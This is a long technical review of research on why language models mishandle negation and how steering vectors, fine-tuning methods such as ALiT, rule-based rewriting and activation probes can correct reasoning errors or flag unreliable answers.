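A model can detect a "not" and shift its preferences toward the right answer, yet still give the wrong one. Zhou and colleagues measured how often this happens in their paired prompts with "not" and "indeed". For each pair, they chose one correct answer to the negated prompt (such as "dog" for an animal that is not an amphibian) and one to the affirmative prompt ("frog"), then compared the model's scores for the two words.

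Accuracy is the share of negated prompts for which "dog" scores higher than "frog". Sensitivity is the share of pairs in which "dog" does better relative to "frog" with "not" than with "indeed", by however little. A pair can count towards sensitivity but not accuracy, as with these invented scores:

| Prompt | "dog" | "frog" | Lead of "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|
| An animal that is indeed an amphibian is a | 7 | 12 | −5 |
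| An animal that is not an amphibian is a | 9 | 10 | −1 |

The "not" shifts the scores in the right direction, cutting the lead of "frog" from 5 points to 1. But "frog" still has the higher score, so the answer to the negated prompt is wrong.

Six open models with around seven billion parameters had an accuracy of 45 to 58% on negated prompts, compared with 92 to 97% on affirmative ones. They weren't guessing, because their sensitivity was at least 95% and guessing would give about 50% on both measures. The "not" affected their answer scores, but often too weakly to overcome their preference for "frog". The choice of answer words made little difference. When Zhou and colleagues averaged the scores of several right and several wrong answers, accuracy was 53 to 64% and sensitivity at least 97%.

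Sensitivity is an easy test to pass, because a shift of 0.1 points counts as much as a shift of 10. Part of the shift may also come from "indeed" strengthening "frog" in the affirmative prompt. The measure therefore shows that the models respond differently to "indeed" and "not", without showing that they work out what "not an amphibian" means.

### Late attention that favours the familiar answer

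Zhou and colleagues attribute many of the wrong answers to attention heads in the later layers, which raise the score of "frog" even when the prompt contains "not". They call these shortcut heads because the heads seem to respond to the association between "amphibian" and "frog" regardless of the negation. The bias seems to develop early in training. In saved versions of OLMo-2, accuracy on negated prompts first fell sharply and then partly recovered, although the model was sensitive to negation early on.

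To counteract the shortcut, the researchers again let the last token attend only to itself and the start-of-prompt marker, this time from a chosen layer onward. The late heads could no longer bring in anything from "amphibian", while the MLPs worked as usual. They tried every starting layer and reported the best result for each model.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Restriction starts at layer |
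|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.5% | 67.8% | 17 of 32 |
| Mistral-7B | 45.2% | 65.9% | 18 of 32 |
| Gemma-2 | 49.7% | 66.1% | 27 of 42 |
| OLMo-2 | 54.0% | 68.7% | 21 of 32 |
| Qwen3 | 55.7% | 64.2% | 28 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5 | 57.6% | 65.4% | 23 of 28 |

Skipping the later layers entirely, including their MLPs, helped less. Llama reached only 53.6% and Mistral 61.6%. This suggests that the late MLPs contribute to the right answer and that attention is the main source of the shortcut.

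The figures in the table are somewhat optimistic, because Zhou and colleagues chose the best layer using the same prompts on which they report accuracy. With only 162 distinct questions, the best of 28 to 42 layers will look better than it is. Luck alone is unlikely to explain the gains of 17 and 21 points in Llama and Mistral, but the gains of about 8 points in the two Qwen models are less certain. Choosing the layer on half of the questions and testing it on the other half would show whether the gains hold up.

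Even at the best layer, 31 to 36% of the answers remain wrong, while guessing between the two words would get half wrong. The restriction hardly affected accuracy on the affirmative prompts, but Zhou and colleagues don't report its effect on other tasks. A model that can't attend to the prompt in its later layers may do worse at tasks such as copying a name from a document. The experiment also switches off whole layers of attention, so it doesn't identify which heads are responsible.

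### How often models repeat the original answer

Choosing between two words is an artificial task. Yoon and colleagues instead let models answer freely, using questions adapted from six existing benchmarks. Two of the benchmarks test factual knowledge, two test reasoning about invented people and places, and two ask about pictures. They negated each question in four ways. GPT-5.6 Luna then removed questions that were ungrammatical or ambiguous, or in which the negation changed more than it should. Most of the rejected questions contained "never", which adds a reference to time. This left 105,048 pairs of original and negated questions.

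They considered only questions that a model had answered correctly without the negation, as Kim and colleagues' definition of "negation blindness" requires.

| Model | Repeats the original answer | New answers of the right type |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct | 71.1% | 87.2% |
| Gemma 3-4B | 60.9% | 94.3% |
| Gemma 3-12B | 52.6% | 96.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.0% | 95.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.7% | 95.3% |
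| Gemma 3-27B | 37.4% | 97.8% |

The two remaining models, Qwen3.5-9B and OLMo 3-7B, repeated their answers in 47.1% and 54.0% of cases. Larger Gemma models did better, and *Towards the Roots of the Negation Problem* (2025) also found that increasing model size may help. But larger size doesn't solve the problem, since two recent commercial models still fail in 40 to 52% of cases.

These rates could be too high or too low. People rarely ask "What is not the capital of Spain?", so a model may treat the "not" as a mistake and answer the question without it. On the other hand, the test doesn't check whether a new answer is factually right. If a footballer is also a coach, a model that completes "His occupation is not" with "coach" has changed its answer but is still wrong. Another source of uncertainty is that GPT-5.6 Luna judged all the answers, including its own. Its verdicts matched the majority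 of three human judges 96% of the time, but the humans checked only answers from Gemma 3-12B.

Models tended to repeat their original answer more often when they had given it a higher probability, although the strength of this relationship varied between models. Repetition was also more likely when a model tended to give the same answer to many negated questions, which Yoon and colleagues call negation bias. A model that usually answers "Paris" when asked what is not a country's capital will usually be right about Spain but wrong about France. In 42 of 44 combinations of model and benchmark, models changed their answer less often when the original answer was also their usual answer to negated questions.

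### Is the negation too weak or missing?

Yoon and colleagues compared Gemma 3-12B's successes and failures in handling negation. The attention head in layer 31 that uses "Spain" to retrieve "Madrid" reduces its attention to such words in both successes and failures, but by less when the model fails.

| Outcome | Attention in the original question | Attention in the negated question |
|---|---|---|
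| model changes its answer | 36.3% | 8.6% |
| model repeats its answer | 38.1% | 17.2% |

Question difficulty can't fully explain the difference. For the 150 questions where the model succeeded with some forms of negation and failed with others, the head's attention in the negated question was still 16.2% for failures and 8.5% for successes.

The researchers then strengthened the effects of negation in 606 cases where the model had repeated its answer. They removed the information that five attention heads take from words like "Spain", doubled the change that negation makes to 256 selected neurons, or did both.

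| Intervention on Gemma 3-12B | Cases in which the original answer remains |
|---|---|
| none | 100% |
| five heads | 94.9% |
| 256 neurons | 58.6% |
| both | 57.6% |

The combined intervention removed 40.9 percentage points more repetitions than the same intervention on random components, so the effect is specific to the selected components. It also reduced repetition in three other models, to between 54 and 67%. The necessary change was therefore present but too small in many of the failures. But more than half of the repeated answers remained in every model, and the measure doesn't show whether the new answers were suitable.

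Yoon and colleagues' explanation is that suppression is too weak to overcome a confident answer, but the results support only part of it. If failures occurred because the model retrieved "Madrid" more strongly, the selected heads should support the original answer more in failures than in successes. The researchers tested four models and didn't find this pattern. In Gemma 3-4B, the support was weaker in failures. So confident answers are harder to change, but the source of the extra confidence remains unknown.

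The small effect of the five heads also seems to conflict with Zhou and colleagues' findings. They raised accuracy by 17 points in Llama 3.1-8B by restricting late attention, whereas Yoon and colleagues' intervention on five heads in the instruction-tuned version left 97.2% of the repeated answers unchanged. The difference in scale may explain this, because Zhou and colleagues' intervention affects every head in about half of the network. Many heads may each contribute a little to the original answer.

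Zhou and colleagues attribute the errors to a shortcut that competes with the negation mechanism, while Yoon and colleagues attribute them to weakness in the mechanism itself. A head that still gives 17.2% of its attention to "Spain" fits both explanations, since it supports "Madrid" despite the "not" and has also reduced its attention too little. Neither group tested the other's intervention on its own prompts, which would show whether the explanations differ.

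### Training the model to make a larger change

If the change goes in the right direction but is too small, one can train the model to make a larger one. Yoon and colleagues do this with a method called Adaptive Logit Inversion Training (ALiT). A logit is the score that a model gives a token before it converts the scores into probabilities. For each pair of questions, they take the logits of the original question, z_orig, and of the negated one, z_neg, and extend the difference between them:

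z_target = z_orig + β(z_neg − z_orig)

With β = 1, the target is the model's current output for the negated question. Larger values exaggerate the effect of the negation. The method uses the smallest β that puts some other token ahead of the original answer by at least m, where m is the original answer's lead over the runner-up in the original question. A larger original lead therefore requires a larger correction.

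Suppose each city is one token and the logits are as follows:

| | Madrid | Barcelona | Paris |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original question | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| Negated question (β = 1) | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| β = 2 | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| β = 3 (target) | 4 | 6 | 8 |

Here m is 10 − 6 = 4. At β = 2, "Paris" leads "Madrid" by only 1 point, so the method raises β to 3, where the lead is 4. If "Madrid" had scored 14 in the original question and 12 in the negated one, m would be 8 and β would have to be about 5.7. Yoon and colleagues limit β to 20 and leave it at 1 if no larger value can produce the required lead.

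Training then moves the model's probabilities for the first token of its answer to the negated question closer to the target probabilities. A second term in the objective, with four times the weight, penalises changes to the model's answers to the original questions. The researchers trained Gemma 3-12B on 14,951 pairs from PopQA, one of the factual benchmarks. They kept the original weights fixed and trained only small matrices added to them.

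They compared ALiT with three standard methods, which they gave the same protection for the original answers:

- Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to give a particular alternative, taken at random from another question of the same kind. For the question about Spain, it might be "Rome".
- Unlikelihood training lowers the probability of "Madrid" without specifying an alternative.
- Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains the model to prefer "Rome" to "Madrid" more strongly than it did before training.

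On new questions from PopQA, ALiT raised the share of changed answers from 58.1% to 96.6%. The table shows results on the other five benchmarks, which were not in the training data. The middle column is the product of the two columns before it, and estimates how often the model both changes its answer and gives one of the right type.

| Method | Answer changes | New answer is of the right type | Both | Diversity | General ability |
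|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 46.9% | 96.6% | 45% | 80.1% | 78.0% |
| ALiT | 85.0% | 97.6% | 83% | 76.3% | 77.7% |
| Fine-tuning | 86.5% | 99.1% | 86% | 39.1% | 77.0% |
| Unlikelihood | 89.4% | 57.7% | 52% | 84.5% | 78.0% |
| DPO | 99.2% | 52.6% | 52% | 83.7% | 77.4% |

Unlikelihood training and DPO almost always stop the model from answering "Madrid", but over 40% of the new answers are of the wrong type. Unlikelihood training gives the model no information about what to say instead. DPO includes an alternative answer, but it rewards only the gap in likelihood between the two answers, which the model can widen just by making "Madrid" less likely.

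Ordinary fine-tuning did slightly better than ALiT on the first three measures, but it made answers much less diverse. Diversity, which is 100% minus the share of the most common answer within a category, fell from 90.9% to 8.0% on PopQA, so a single answer made up about 92% of the responses in an average category. This is a problem when that answer is the one to avoid. In those cases, fine-tuning lowered the share of changed answers from 34.2% to 18.8%, while in the others the share rose from 53.2% to 94.8%.

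Part of this problem may come from fine-tuning on randomly drawn alternatives. The best the model can learn from them is to give many cities similar probabilities. The evaluation always takes the most probable answer, which could then be the same city each time. Fine-tuning on alternatives chosen for each question might preserve more variety.

Yoon and colleagues report that ALiT raised the share of changed answers to 40.2% when the original answer was the usual one under negation and to 67.1% when it wasn't. These figures are hard to reconcile with its overall rates of 96.6% on PopQA and 85.0% elsewhere, because an average of two groups can't be higher than both. The researchers don't explain the discrepancy, so the diversity scores are better evidence that ALiT avoids the collapse seen with fine-tuning.

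The measured side effects were small. Accuracy on the original questions from the five benchmarks stayed at about 37%, and the average on four general tests of knowledge, common sense, mathematics and following instructions fell by 0.4 points. However, the researchers trained only one model. All the test questions also ask for an answer other than the original one, so the results don't show whether ALiT helps a model judge "Paris is not in Australia" or draw a conclusion from a negated premise.

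### Calculating the negated answer from the affirmative one

ALiT uses the affirmative question only during training. Asher and Bhar (2024), in *Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them*, use it each time the model answers. They argue that a model shouldn't process "not" like any other token. Negation should instead be an operation on whatever it applies to, following the rule

P(not A) = 1 − P(A)

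Their theoretical argument is that a language model's probabilities can't obey this rule. The probabilities of a statement and its negation should add up to 1, but a model divides its probability among all possible texts, so these two get less than 1 in total. The argument is valid for the probability that a text appears, but it doesn't show that the model lacks a consistent representation of truth, because likely text is not the same as true text, as Marks and Tegmark's negated city sentences illustrate.

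In the experiments, Asher and Bhar's method acts on the model's output, although they describe it as an operation on the model's internal representations. To complete "The capital of France is not", they take the model's probabilities for the version without "not" and subtract each from 1.

| City | "The capital of France is" | "The capital of France is not" |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.80 | 0.20 |
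| Toulouse | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| Marseille | 0.05 | 0.95 |

The new values add up to 2 because each is the probability that one statement is true, and several statements can be true together. The method picks "Marseille", which has the highest value.

On a set of 2,926 fill-in-the-blank questions, RoBERTa-large gave the same completion with and without the negation 1,038 times. Extra training on questions and answers reduced this to 743, and Asher and Bhar's method reduced it to zero. Their method always changes the answer because it reverses the order of the five most probable completions, which puts the original answer last. Six of RoBERTa's new completions were ungrammatical or meaningless, compared with 162 of BERT's. The method could also go wrong when several completions are true. If the model's five completions of "Birds can ___" were all things that birds do, the method would complete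 "Birds cannot ___" with one of them.

The rule is more informative when the model must judge whether one sentence follows from another. On one set of negated sentence pairs, Llama-2-7B was right 46% of the time after training on affirmative pairs. When Asher and Bhar had it judge only affirmative sentences and used rules to calculate the answers for the negated ones, accuracy rose to 73%. The same rules gave 96% when applied to the correct judgments for the affirmative sentences, so most of the remaining errors came from the model's judgments.

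Applying the rules requires knowing what the "not" covers. In "A man with blue shoes was not sleeping", it doesn't cover the shoes. Asher and Bhar marked this scope by hand. On another dataset, again with correct affirmative judgments, accuracy was 94% with the marked scope and 85% when they assumed that the negation covered the whole sentence. Using the method on ordinary text would require a reliable way to find the scope and write the affirmative version.

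### Warning the model about negation

A prompt can show the model how to carry out similar steps itself. *Negated Complementary Commonsense using Large Language Models* (2023) gave GPT-3 five worked examples. Each one restates the question without "not", reasons about that version and answers it, then applies the negation. This method requires no access to the model's activations or weights, but the model has to write more text for every question.

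Adding a short warning to the prompt takes even less effort. In *This is not a Disimprovement*, Barreto and Jana (2025) asked models whether statements were true or false and added instructions such as "Pay attention to any negation (words like 'not', 'no', 'never', etc.)". Another prompt described the model as an expert in analysing negation. They tested the prompts on about 90,000 sentences.

| Model | No warning | Best of four prompts | Worst of four prompts |
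|---|---|---|---|
| Granite-3.0-2B | 57.8% | 60.9% | 59.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 66.9% | 68.6% | 64.4% |
| FLAN-T5 Base | 50.8% | 51.2% | 50.3% |
| GPT-2 Large | 50.0% | 50.2% | 49.7% |
| Qwen1.5-1.8B | 53.6% | 53.0% | 50.0% |

The largest gain was 3.2 percentage points, and every prompt made Qwen1.5-1.8B worse. Changes unrelated to the content had effects of a similar size. Swapping the order of the question and the warning changed the accuracy of two Qwen1.5 models by more than 2 points, in opposite directions.

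Barreto and Jana also report that Granite-3.0-2B gained 25.1 points on one type of sentence, rising from 7.2 to 32.4%. In these sentences an unsuitable word replaces a suitable one, as in "A use may be a document in certain contexts", which is false. That example contains no "not", so the gain is weak evidence that the model processes negation better. A model can also score well on such sentences by favouring one of the two answers. FLAN-T5 Base got 90% of them right without a warning, although its overall accuracy was close to guessing.

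The warnings do seem to affect attention. The one that lists negation words increased Qwen2.5-14B's attention to such words by about a third, but its accuracy fell from 66.9% to 66.3%. This fits Zhou and colleagues' finding that models usually respond to "not" even when they answer wrongly, so increasing their attention to it isn't enough to correct the errors.

### Which corrections needed the internal findings?

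| Correction | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Restricting late attention | access to attention, and the layer from which to restrict it |
| Doubling the effect on neurons | access to activations, and knowledge of which neurons to change |
| ALiT | the model's output scores, and the ability to train it |
| Fine-tuning, unlikelihood training, DPO | examples of answers, and the ability to train the model |
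| Subtracting from 1 | output probabilities, an affirmative version and the scope of the "not" |
| Prompts | only the text of the question |

Only the neuron intervention depends on knowing what particular components do, since changing random neurons had little effect. Restricting attention requires access to the network, but someone could have found the best layer by trying them all, without knowing about shortcut heads.

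Yoon and colleagues present ALiT as a result of their internal analysis, but its formula contains no head, neuron or direction in activation space. It relies on two facts, both visible in the model's output. The first is that "not" tends to shift preferences the right way but too little, which Zhou and colleagues' sensitivity measure already shows using only output scores. The second is the link between confidence and repetition, which Yoon and colleagues found by comparing answers. The internal experiments did give a reason to expect ALiT to work, because amplifying the effect of negation on the selected neurons had corrected some of the failures.

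ALiT also corrected more errors than the direct interventions in the same model. It reduced the share of repeated answers by about 92% on PopQA and 72% on the other benchmarks. Changing heads and neurons together removed about 42% of them on two factual benchmarks. The comparison is rough because ALiT adjusts weights throughout the network over thousands of examples, while the intervention changes a few components by a fixed amount.

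Two experiments would clarify how much the diagnosis contributed. One is to train with the same β for every question. If that worked as well as ALiT, adapting the correction to the model's confidence would be unnecessary. The other is to examine the heads and neurons again after training. If the layer-31 head then gave "Spain" much less attention in the negated questions that the model used to get wrong, ALiT would have strengthened the existing mechanism. If its attention had hardly changed, ALiT would have corrected the answers in some other way.

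## Using detectors to correct other reasoning errors

Researchers have also tried to correct errors unrelated to negation, such as accepting a bad argument because its conclusion is believable. Many of these attempts use steering, in the hope that a probe that detects an error also supplies the vector for correcting it.

### From a detector to a steering vector

The usual procedure has four steps.

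1. Collect activations from cases where the model succeeds and cases where it fails, and train a detector to separate them.
2. Turn the detector into a vector v. This can be the probe's weights or the difference between the two groups' average activations.
3. Choose the layer, the strength α and the trigger, which determines whether to steer on every input or only on some.
4. Run the model on new questions with and without steering, and count both the errors corrected and the correct answers spoiled.

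The steering itself is a single addition:

h′ = h + αv

The fourth step requires counting both the errors that steering corrects and the correct answers it spoils. If a model gets 65 of 100 questions right, and steering corrects 10 of the 35 errors but spoils 10 of the 65 correct answers, accuracy doesn't change. A test on only the 35 errors would miss the 10 spoiled answers and make the steering vector look successful.

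A direction can detect an error perfectly and still do nothing when added. Suppose an activation has two entries. The first is s + n, where s is 1 if the reasoning is sound and −1 if it is faulty, and n is unrelated variation that averages zero. The second entry is just n. The best detector subtracts the second entry from the first, which leaves exactly s, so its direction is (1, −1). Now suppose that later layers choose the answer using the sum of the two entries. For a faulty case with n = 2, steering has these effects:

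| | Activation | Detector (first − second) | Answer score (first + second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | (1, 2) | −1 | 3 |
| Add the detector's direction, (1, −1) | (2, 1) | 1 | 3 |
| Add the difference between averages, (2, 0) | (3, 2) | 1 | 5 |

Both vectors make the detector classify the reasoning as sound, but only the difference between averages changes the answer score. Something similar may explain why Marks and Tegmark's logistic regression directions classified statements well but only weakly affected the model's answers.

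The difference between averages can fail too, because part of it may reflect something that only correlates with the errors, such as length. The model may also use the same direction for something else, in which case steering will make other answers worse.

### Steering towards reasoning or recall

Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a direction that separates questions requiring reasoning from those requiring recall. GPT-4o scored questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, from 0 for pure recall to 1 for pure reasoning. The researchers added maths problems to the reasoning group and factual questions to the recall group. They subtracted the recall group's average activation at the last token of the question from the reasoning group's, and called the resulting directions linear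 reasoning features, or LiReFs. In LLaMA3-8B, a question's position along this direction correlated at 0.84 with GPT-4o's score.

They steered four base models by adding the vector, scaled by α, to every token of the question in one layer. α was positive for reasoning questions and negative for recall questions, and they tuned it on separate validation questions.

| Model | MMLU-Pro, reasoning | GSM8K (maths) | MMLU-Pro, recall |
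|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B | 24.2 → 33.5% | 49.0 → 53.1% | 41.1 → 48.3% |
| Gemma2-9B | 29.2 → 44.7% | 61.9 → 63.5% | 37.5 → 50.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 20.8 → 21.7% | 35.1 → 36.2% | 37.8 → 43.6% |
| OLMo2-7B | 11.3 → 16.5% | 11.5 → 12.3% | 19.4 → 25.0% |

Across the six benchmarks, accuracy rose in 22 of 24 combinations of model and benchmark and stayed the same in the other two. Raising α above zero improved accuracy on maths problems, including versions with changed numbers, while lowering it below zero improved accuracy on recall questions. A general disturbance of the model would be unlikely to affect the two kinds of question in opposite ways, so the direction itself seems to matter.

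However, the direction detects a type of question, not an error, and the researchers chose the sign of α for each benchmark. Anyone using the method on mixed questions would first have to classify each one.

In a test closer to error correction, Hong and colleagues selected 184 MMLU-Pro questions that LLaMA3-8B had answered wrongly and whose position along the direction conflicted with GPT-4o's score. One question was about the speed of a sound wave with four times the frequency of another. The model calculated a quarter of the speed, although speed doesn't depend on frequency, and steering it towards recall produced the right answer. Steering corrected 21% of the 184 errors. Because the set contained only errors, the test couldn't show whether steering also made correct answers wrong.

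### Steering against believable conclusions

A syllogism is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, whether or not the conclusion is true. Language models, like people, are often swayed by how believable the content is, a bias called a content effect. For example, a model may accept "All students read; some readers are professors; therefore some students are professors", although the conclusion doesn't follow.

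In *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2025), Valentino, Kim and colleagues generated about 16,000 syllogisms, including plausible and implausible examples of both valid and invalid arguments. They ran eight models on 2,400 training arguments and subtracted the average activation for wrong judgments from the average for correct ones. They then used this difference to steer the models at the last token, in the third quarter of the layers, where probes detected validity best.

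The table shows six of the models. The content effect is an average of two kinds of accuracy gap, one between plausible and implausible arguments and one between valid and invalid arguments of equal plausibility.

| Model | Accuracy | Content effect (points) | Best α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-1B | 58.2 → 73.6% | 44.0 → 6.4 | −0.9 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 78.3 → 85.1% | 30.8 → 14.0 | 0.9 |
| Gemma 2-9B | 85.0 → 83.3% | 8.5 → 1.9 | 0.6 |
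| Qwen 2.5-7B | 88.9 → 89.9% | 5.4 → 1.0 | −1.5 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 77.8%, no gain | 17.5, no gain | 0 |
| Qwen 2.5-3B | 85.3%, no gain | 7.1, no gain | 0 |

The researchers chose the α with the highest ratio of accuracy to content effect. This ratio can rise even when accuracy falls. For Gemma 2-9B, it more than quadrupled while accuracy fell by 1.7 points.

Two of these models did best with a negative α, meaning the researchers subtracted the vector. This is surprising because the vector points from wrong judgments towards correct ones. Valentino and colleagues found that a negative α generally improved accuracy on valid arguments and a positive α on invalid ones. Much of the gain may therefore come from correcting a model's tendency to favour one verdict. If a model accepts some invalid arguments and rejects some valid ones, using the same α for every argument will correct some mistakes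 and cause others.

For the two models that didn't respond, the researchers chose the sign separately for each argument, with a method called K-CAST. It finds the training activations most similar to the current one, checks whether most of them came from valid arguments, and steers towards the matching verdict. This raised Llama 3.2-3B's accuracy from 77.8% to 92.6%. Qwen 2.5-3B's accuracy stayed at 85.3%, but its content effect fell from 7.1 to 5.2.

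The trigger in K-CAST predicts the answer itself (whether the argument is valid) rather than detecting an error. Software could report that prediction directly, without steering the model. The gain in Llama 3.2-3B is good evidence that its activations contained information about validity that its answers didn't reflect. Finding out whether steering adds anything would require comparing the steered model's answers with the trigger's predictions alone.

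The fixed vectors had mixed effects on other tasks. On ProntoQA, which requires deductions from several premises, accuracy rose from 49.6% to 53.6% for Llama 3.2-1B and from 53.6% to 56.4% for Qwen 2.5-7B, but fell from 62.2% to 52.2% for Gemma 2-9B. Gemma also lost 6.4 points on Rulebreakers, a test of cases where formal logic and factual knowledge support different conclusions. Pushing a model towards formal validity could plausibly lower its score on such cases.

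### Steering only when a condition holds

Kalajdzievski (2025), in *The Logical Implication Steering Method for Conditional Interventions on Transformer Generation*, uses one vector to detect a condition and another to change the behaviour. The method, LIMS, applies this rule:

h′ = h + αq if p·x > b; otherwise h′ = h

Here x is the combined output of one layer's attention heads, p is the direction that detects the condition, and b is a threshold. Kalajdzievski computes the steering vector q by taking the average activation for cases with the desired behaviour and subtracting the average for cases that meet the condition but lack the behaviour. Because p and q are separate, the method doesn't assume that the best detector is also the best steering vector.

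The experiments used Mistral-7B-Instruct, with 100 training examples per task. The last column shows the results of training with DPO instead.

| Condition | Desired behaviour | No steering | LIMS | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The answer being judged contains invented facts | say "yes" | 53.3% | 83.0% | 98.9% |
| The text doesn't contain the requested information | decline to answer | 61.8% | 79.6% | 61.9% |
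| The request is harmful | refuse | 61.7% | 85.0% | 99.8% |

DPO did better than LIMS on two tasks, but training on them lowered the model's score in open-ended conversation from 7.30 to 6.72 for one task and 6.93 for the other. With LIMS, the score stayed at 7.30 or slightly above. As in K-CAST, the condition in the first row is already the answer to the question.

In a fourth task, the vector q made the model reason step by step, and the trigger was set to apply it only when the question was a maths problem. Without steering, the model achieved 55.5% of the accuracy it had when a prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. Steering raised this to 72.2%, with or without the trigger. The trigger did make a difference on other questions, where it kept the average answer close to its unsteered length of 48 tokens instead of letting it grow to 100.

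When the condition holds, the success rate is roughly the chance of detecting it multiplied by the chance that steering then works. If detection succeeds 90% of the time and steering works in 80% of the detected cases, the success rate is 72%. Measuring the two parts separately shows which one to improve. Detection was weaker for invented facts and missing information, while steering was weaker for harmful requests and maths problems.

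### A detectable failure that steering did not correct

Most of these successes involved choosing between two responses or starting a familiar kind of answer. In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, Liu (2026) tried to correct longer chains of reasoning about medical exam questions.

Liu had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answer each of 10,178 questions ten times, and called a wrong answer "overthinking" if it was longer than 200 tokens and at least six of the ten answers to that question were correct. The name is a little misleading, because more than 99% of wrong answers were longer than 200 tokens, so the definition barely depends on how much the model reasoned. These errors look like good candidates for steering, since the model can usually answer the question correctly.

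A probe at the end of the answer distinguished overthinking from other wrong answers with 71.6% accuracy. Always choosing "other" would have been right 66.7% of the time, and the probe found only 34% of the overthinking cases. The paper's abstract reports the 71.6% as balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on each group so that guessing gives 50%, but the detailed results list it as ordinary accuracy and give a balanced accuracy of 62.3%. A separate probe better distinguished overthinking from correct answers, with 81.5% accuracy.

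Liu then tried 29 configurations of fixed linear steering, varying the vector, layer and strength, and ran most of them on all 1,273 test questions. None reliably improved accuracy. The table compares two of them with two other interventions. The counts in the first two rows are approximate because they are calculated from Liu's percentages.

| Intervention | Change in accuracy (points) | Errors corrected | Correct answers spoiled |
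|---|---|---|---|
| Add the vector for the detected type of failure | −0.2 | 142 | 144 |
| Add the vector shared by all types of failure | −12.1 | 125 | 279 |
| Erase the overthinking direction | −3.6 | 131 | 177 |
| Let a small trained network change the activation | +2.8 | 140 | 104 |

The first vector changed hundreds of answers, but it made about as many wrong as it corrected. The 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy runs from −2.8 to +2.4 points, so a small benefit is still possible. Steering along the stronger probe's direction changed accuracy by +1.5 points, which could be chance, and by −3.8 points at double the steering strength. The same code did increase refusals, from 4 to as many as 9 out of 50 borderline requests.

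Liu's explanation is that the overthinking direction overlaps with computation the model needs for the task. On average, about 88% of the squared length of each failure vector lies along a single direction that separates wrong answers from correct ones and is shared by all three types of failure Liu studied. On a subset of 300 questions, erasing the overthinking direction also did more damage than erasing any of ten random directions. Liu acknowledges that these results would fit equally well if the overthinking direction itself were necessary for correct reasoning.

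Liu also suggests using the overlap to predict whether steering will work, because the refusal vector has almost no overlap with the shared direction. This is weak evidence, because a random vector in a space with 4,096 dimensions would also overlap very little with that direction, and random vectors don't make useful steering vectors.

Timing is another possible explanation. A probe detected overthinking with only 54.4% balanced accuracy at the end of the question, before the model had written anything. The signal therefore mostly arises while the model writes, but Liu took most of the vectors from finished answers and added them from the first word. Vectors taken from the end of the question did no harm, but their gains of 0.2 to 1.6 points could also be due to chance.

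Sampling was also less random in the steering tests than in the original answers, which makes overthinking errors less common. When Liu reran 397 training questions with this setting, factual errors made up 68.8% of the wrong answers, and steering can't supply a medical fact that the model never learned.

The null result covers only fixed linear steering, which adds vectors chosen in advance. The trained network in the last row computes a different change for each activation, and its gain was statistically significant (p = 0.025). Steering only when a probe predicted a wrong answer gave no reliable gain on 300 questions. The probe was trained on finished answers, and in unfinished ones it classified over 93% of tokens as probably leading to a wrong answer. Liu did not test K-CAST or Distributed Alignment Search.

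A stronger signal might not have been enough either. Liu cites a medical triage study by Basu and colleagues (2026) in which hazards could be detected from a model's activations with an AUROC of 0.98, but four kinds of intervention failed to turn this into correct answers.

### Withholding answers instead

A detector can be useful even if nobody knows how to correct the error. Software can run the probe on each finished answer and withhold or flag those rated unreliable. This doesn't change the model's computation, so it can't introduce new errors, but it can withhold correct answers.

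For this purpose, Liu trained a probe to distinguish correct from incorrect answers. Its AUROC was 0.716 on held-back answers to training questions and 0.610 on the test questions. The best of five simple uncertainty measures based on the model's output probabilities reached 0.569.

Withholding the 40% of answers with the lowest scores raised accuracy from 66.8% to 72.3% among the rest. For every 1,000 questions, the user would receive 600 answers, about 434 of them correct. About 234 of the 400 withheld answers would have been correct, so the user would lose about a third of the correct answers to gain 5.5 percentage points of accuracy.

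Methods that don't read activations were competitive. Asking the model to state its confidence gave an AUROC of 0.635, although the changed prompt lowered its accuracy by 5.7 points. Taking the most common of ten answers raised accuracy on all the questions by 7.4 points, to 72.7%, without withholding any answers, but used ten times as much computation.

Bao and colleagues propose using truth probes in the same way, and call this selective question answering. They apply probes trained on single statements to Llama-3.1-8B's answers and keep only the answers the probe classifies as correct. They report that this improves the quality of the remaining answers. The approach depends on the probe transferring from statements to answers, and on its probabilities being well calibrated, meaning that about 80% of answers with a score of 0.8 are correct. They found good calibration on some question-answering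 tasks.

An informal experiment on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct found a much clearer signal for questions with no knowable answer, such as predictions about the future. A probe on the last prompt token at layer 15 separated 1,031 unanswerable questions from 2,338 answerable ones with 97.4% balanced accuracy. Yet the model abstained on only 24.4% of the unanswerable questions and 27.4% of the answerable ones, so its abstentions did not follow the distinction the probe detected.

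The answerable questions came from existing benchmarks, while the unanswerable ones were collected specifically for the dataset. The probe may therefore partly detect differences in style or source, the same problem that undermined Sahoo and colleagues' probe for types of reasoning. Some of the unanswerable questions ask for an opinion, so some of the model's replies to them may have been reasonable.

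If the signal remains reliable on questions written in the same style, software could use it to flag unanswerable questions before the model replies. Steering may also work, since in Kalajdzievski's second task it made Mistral-7B decline more often when the text lacked the requested information.

### Applying these methods to negation

None of these researchers set out to correct errors in reasoning about negation. Some of Valentino and colleagues' syllogisms have negated premises, as in "All A are B. No B are C. So no A are C", but their main results combine these syllogisms with affirmative ones.

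Probes detect negation almost perfectly, which gives it one advantage over medical reasoning as a target for conditional steering. A rule such as "if the question is negated, add the vector v" would leave most affirmative questions unchanged, and its success would depend mainly on v. A natural choice for v is the average change that negation makes to the final token's activation. Yoon and colleagues subtracted this change to restore answers such as "Madrid". A new experiment could add more of it to negated questions where the model wrongly repeats its answer to the affirmative version. This would be less promising in Qwen3.5-9B, where subtracting the change had little effect.

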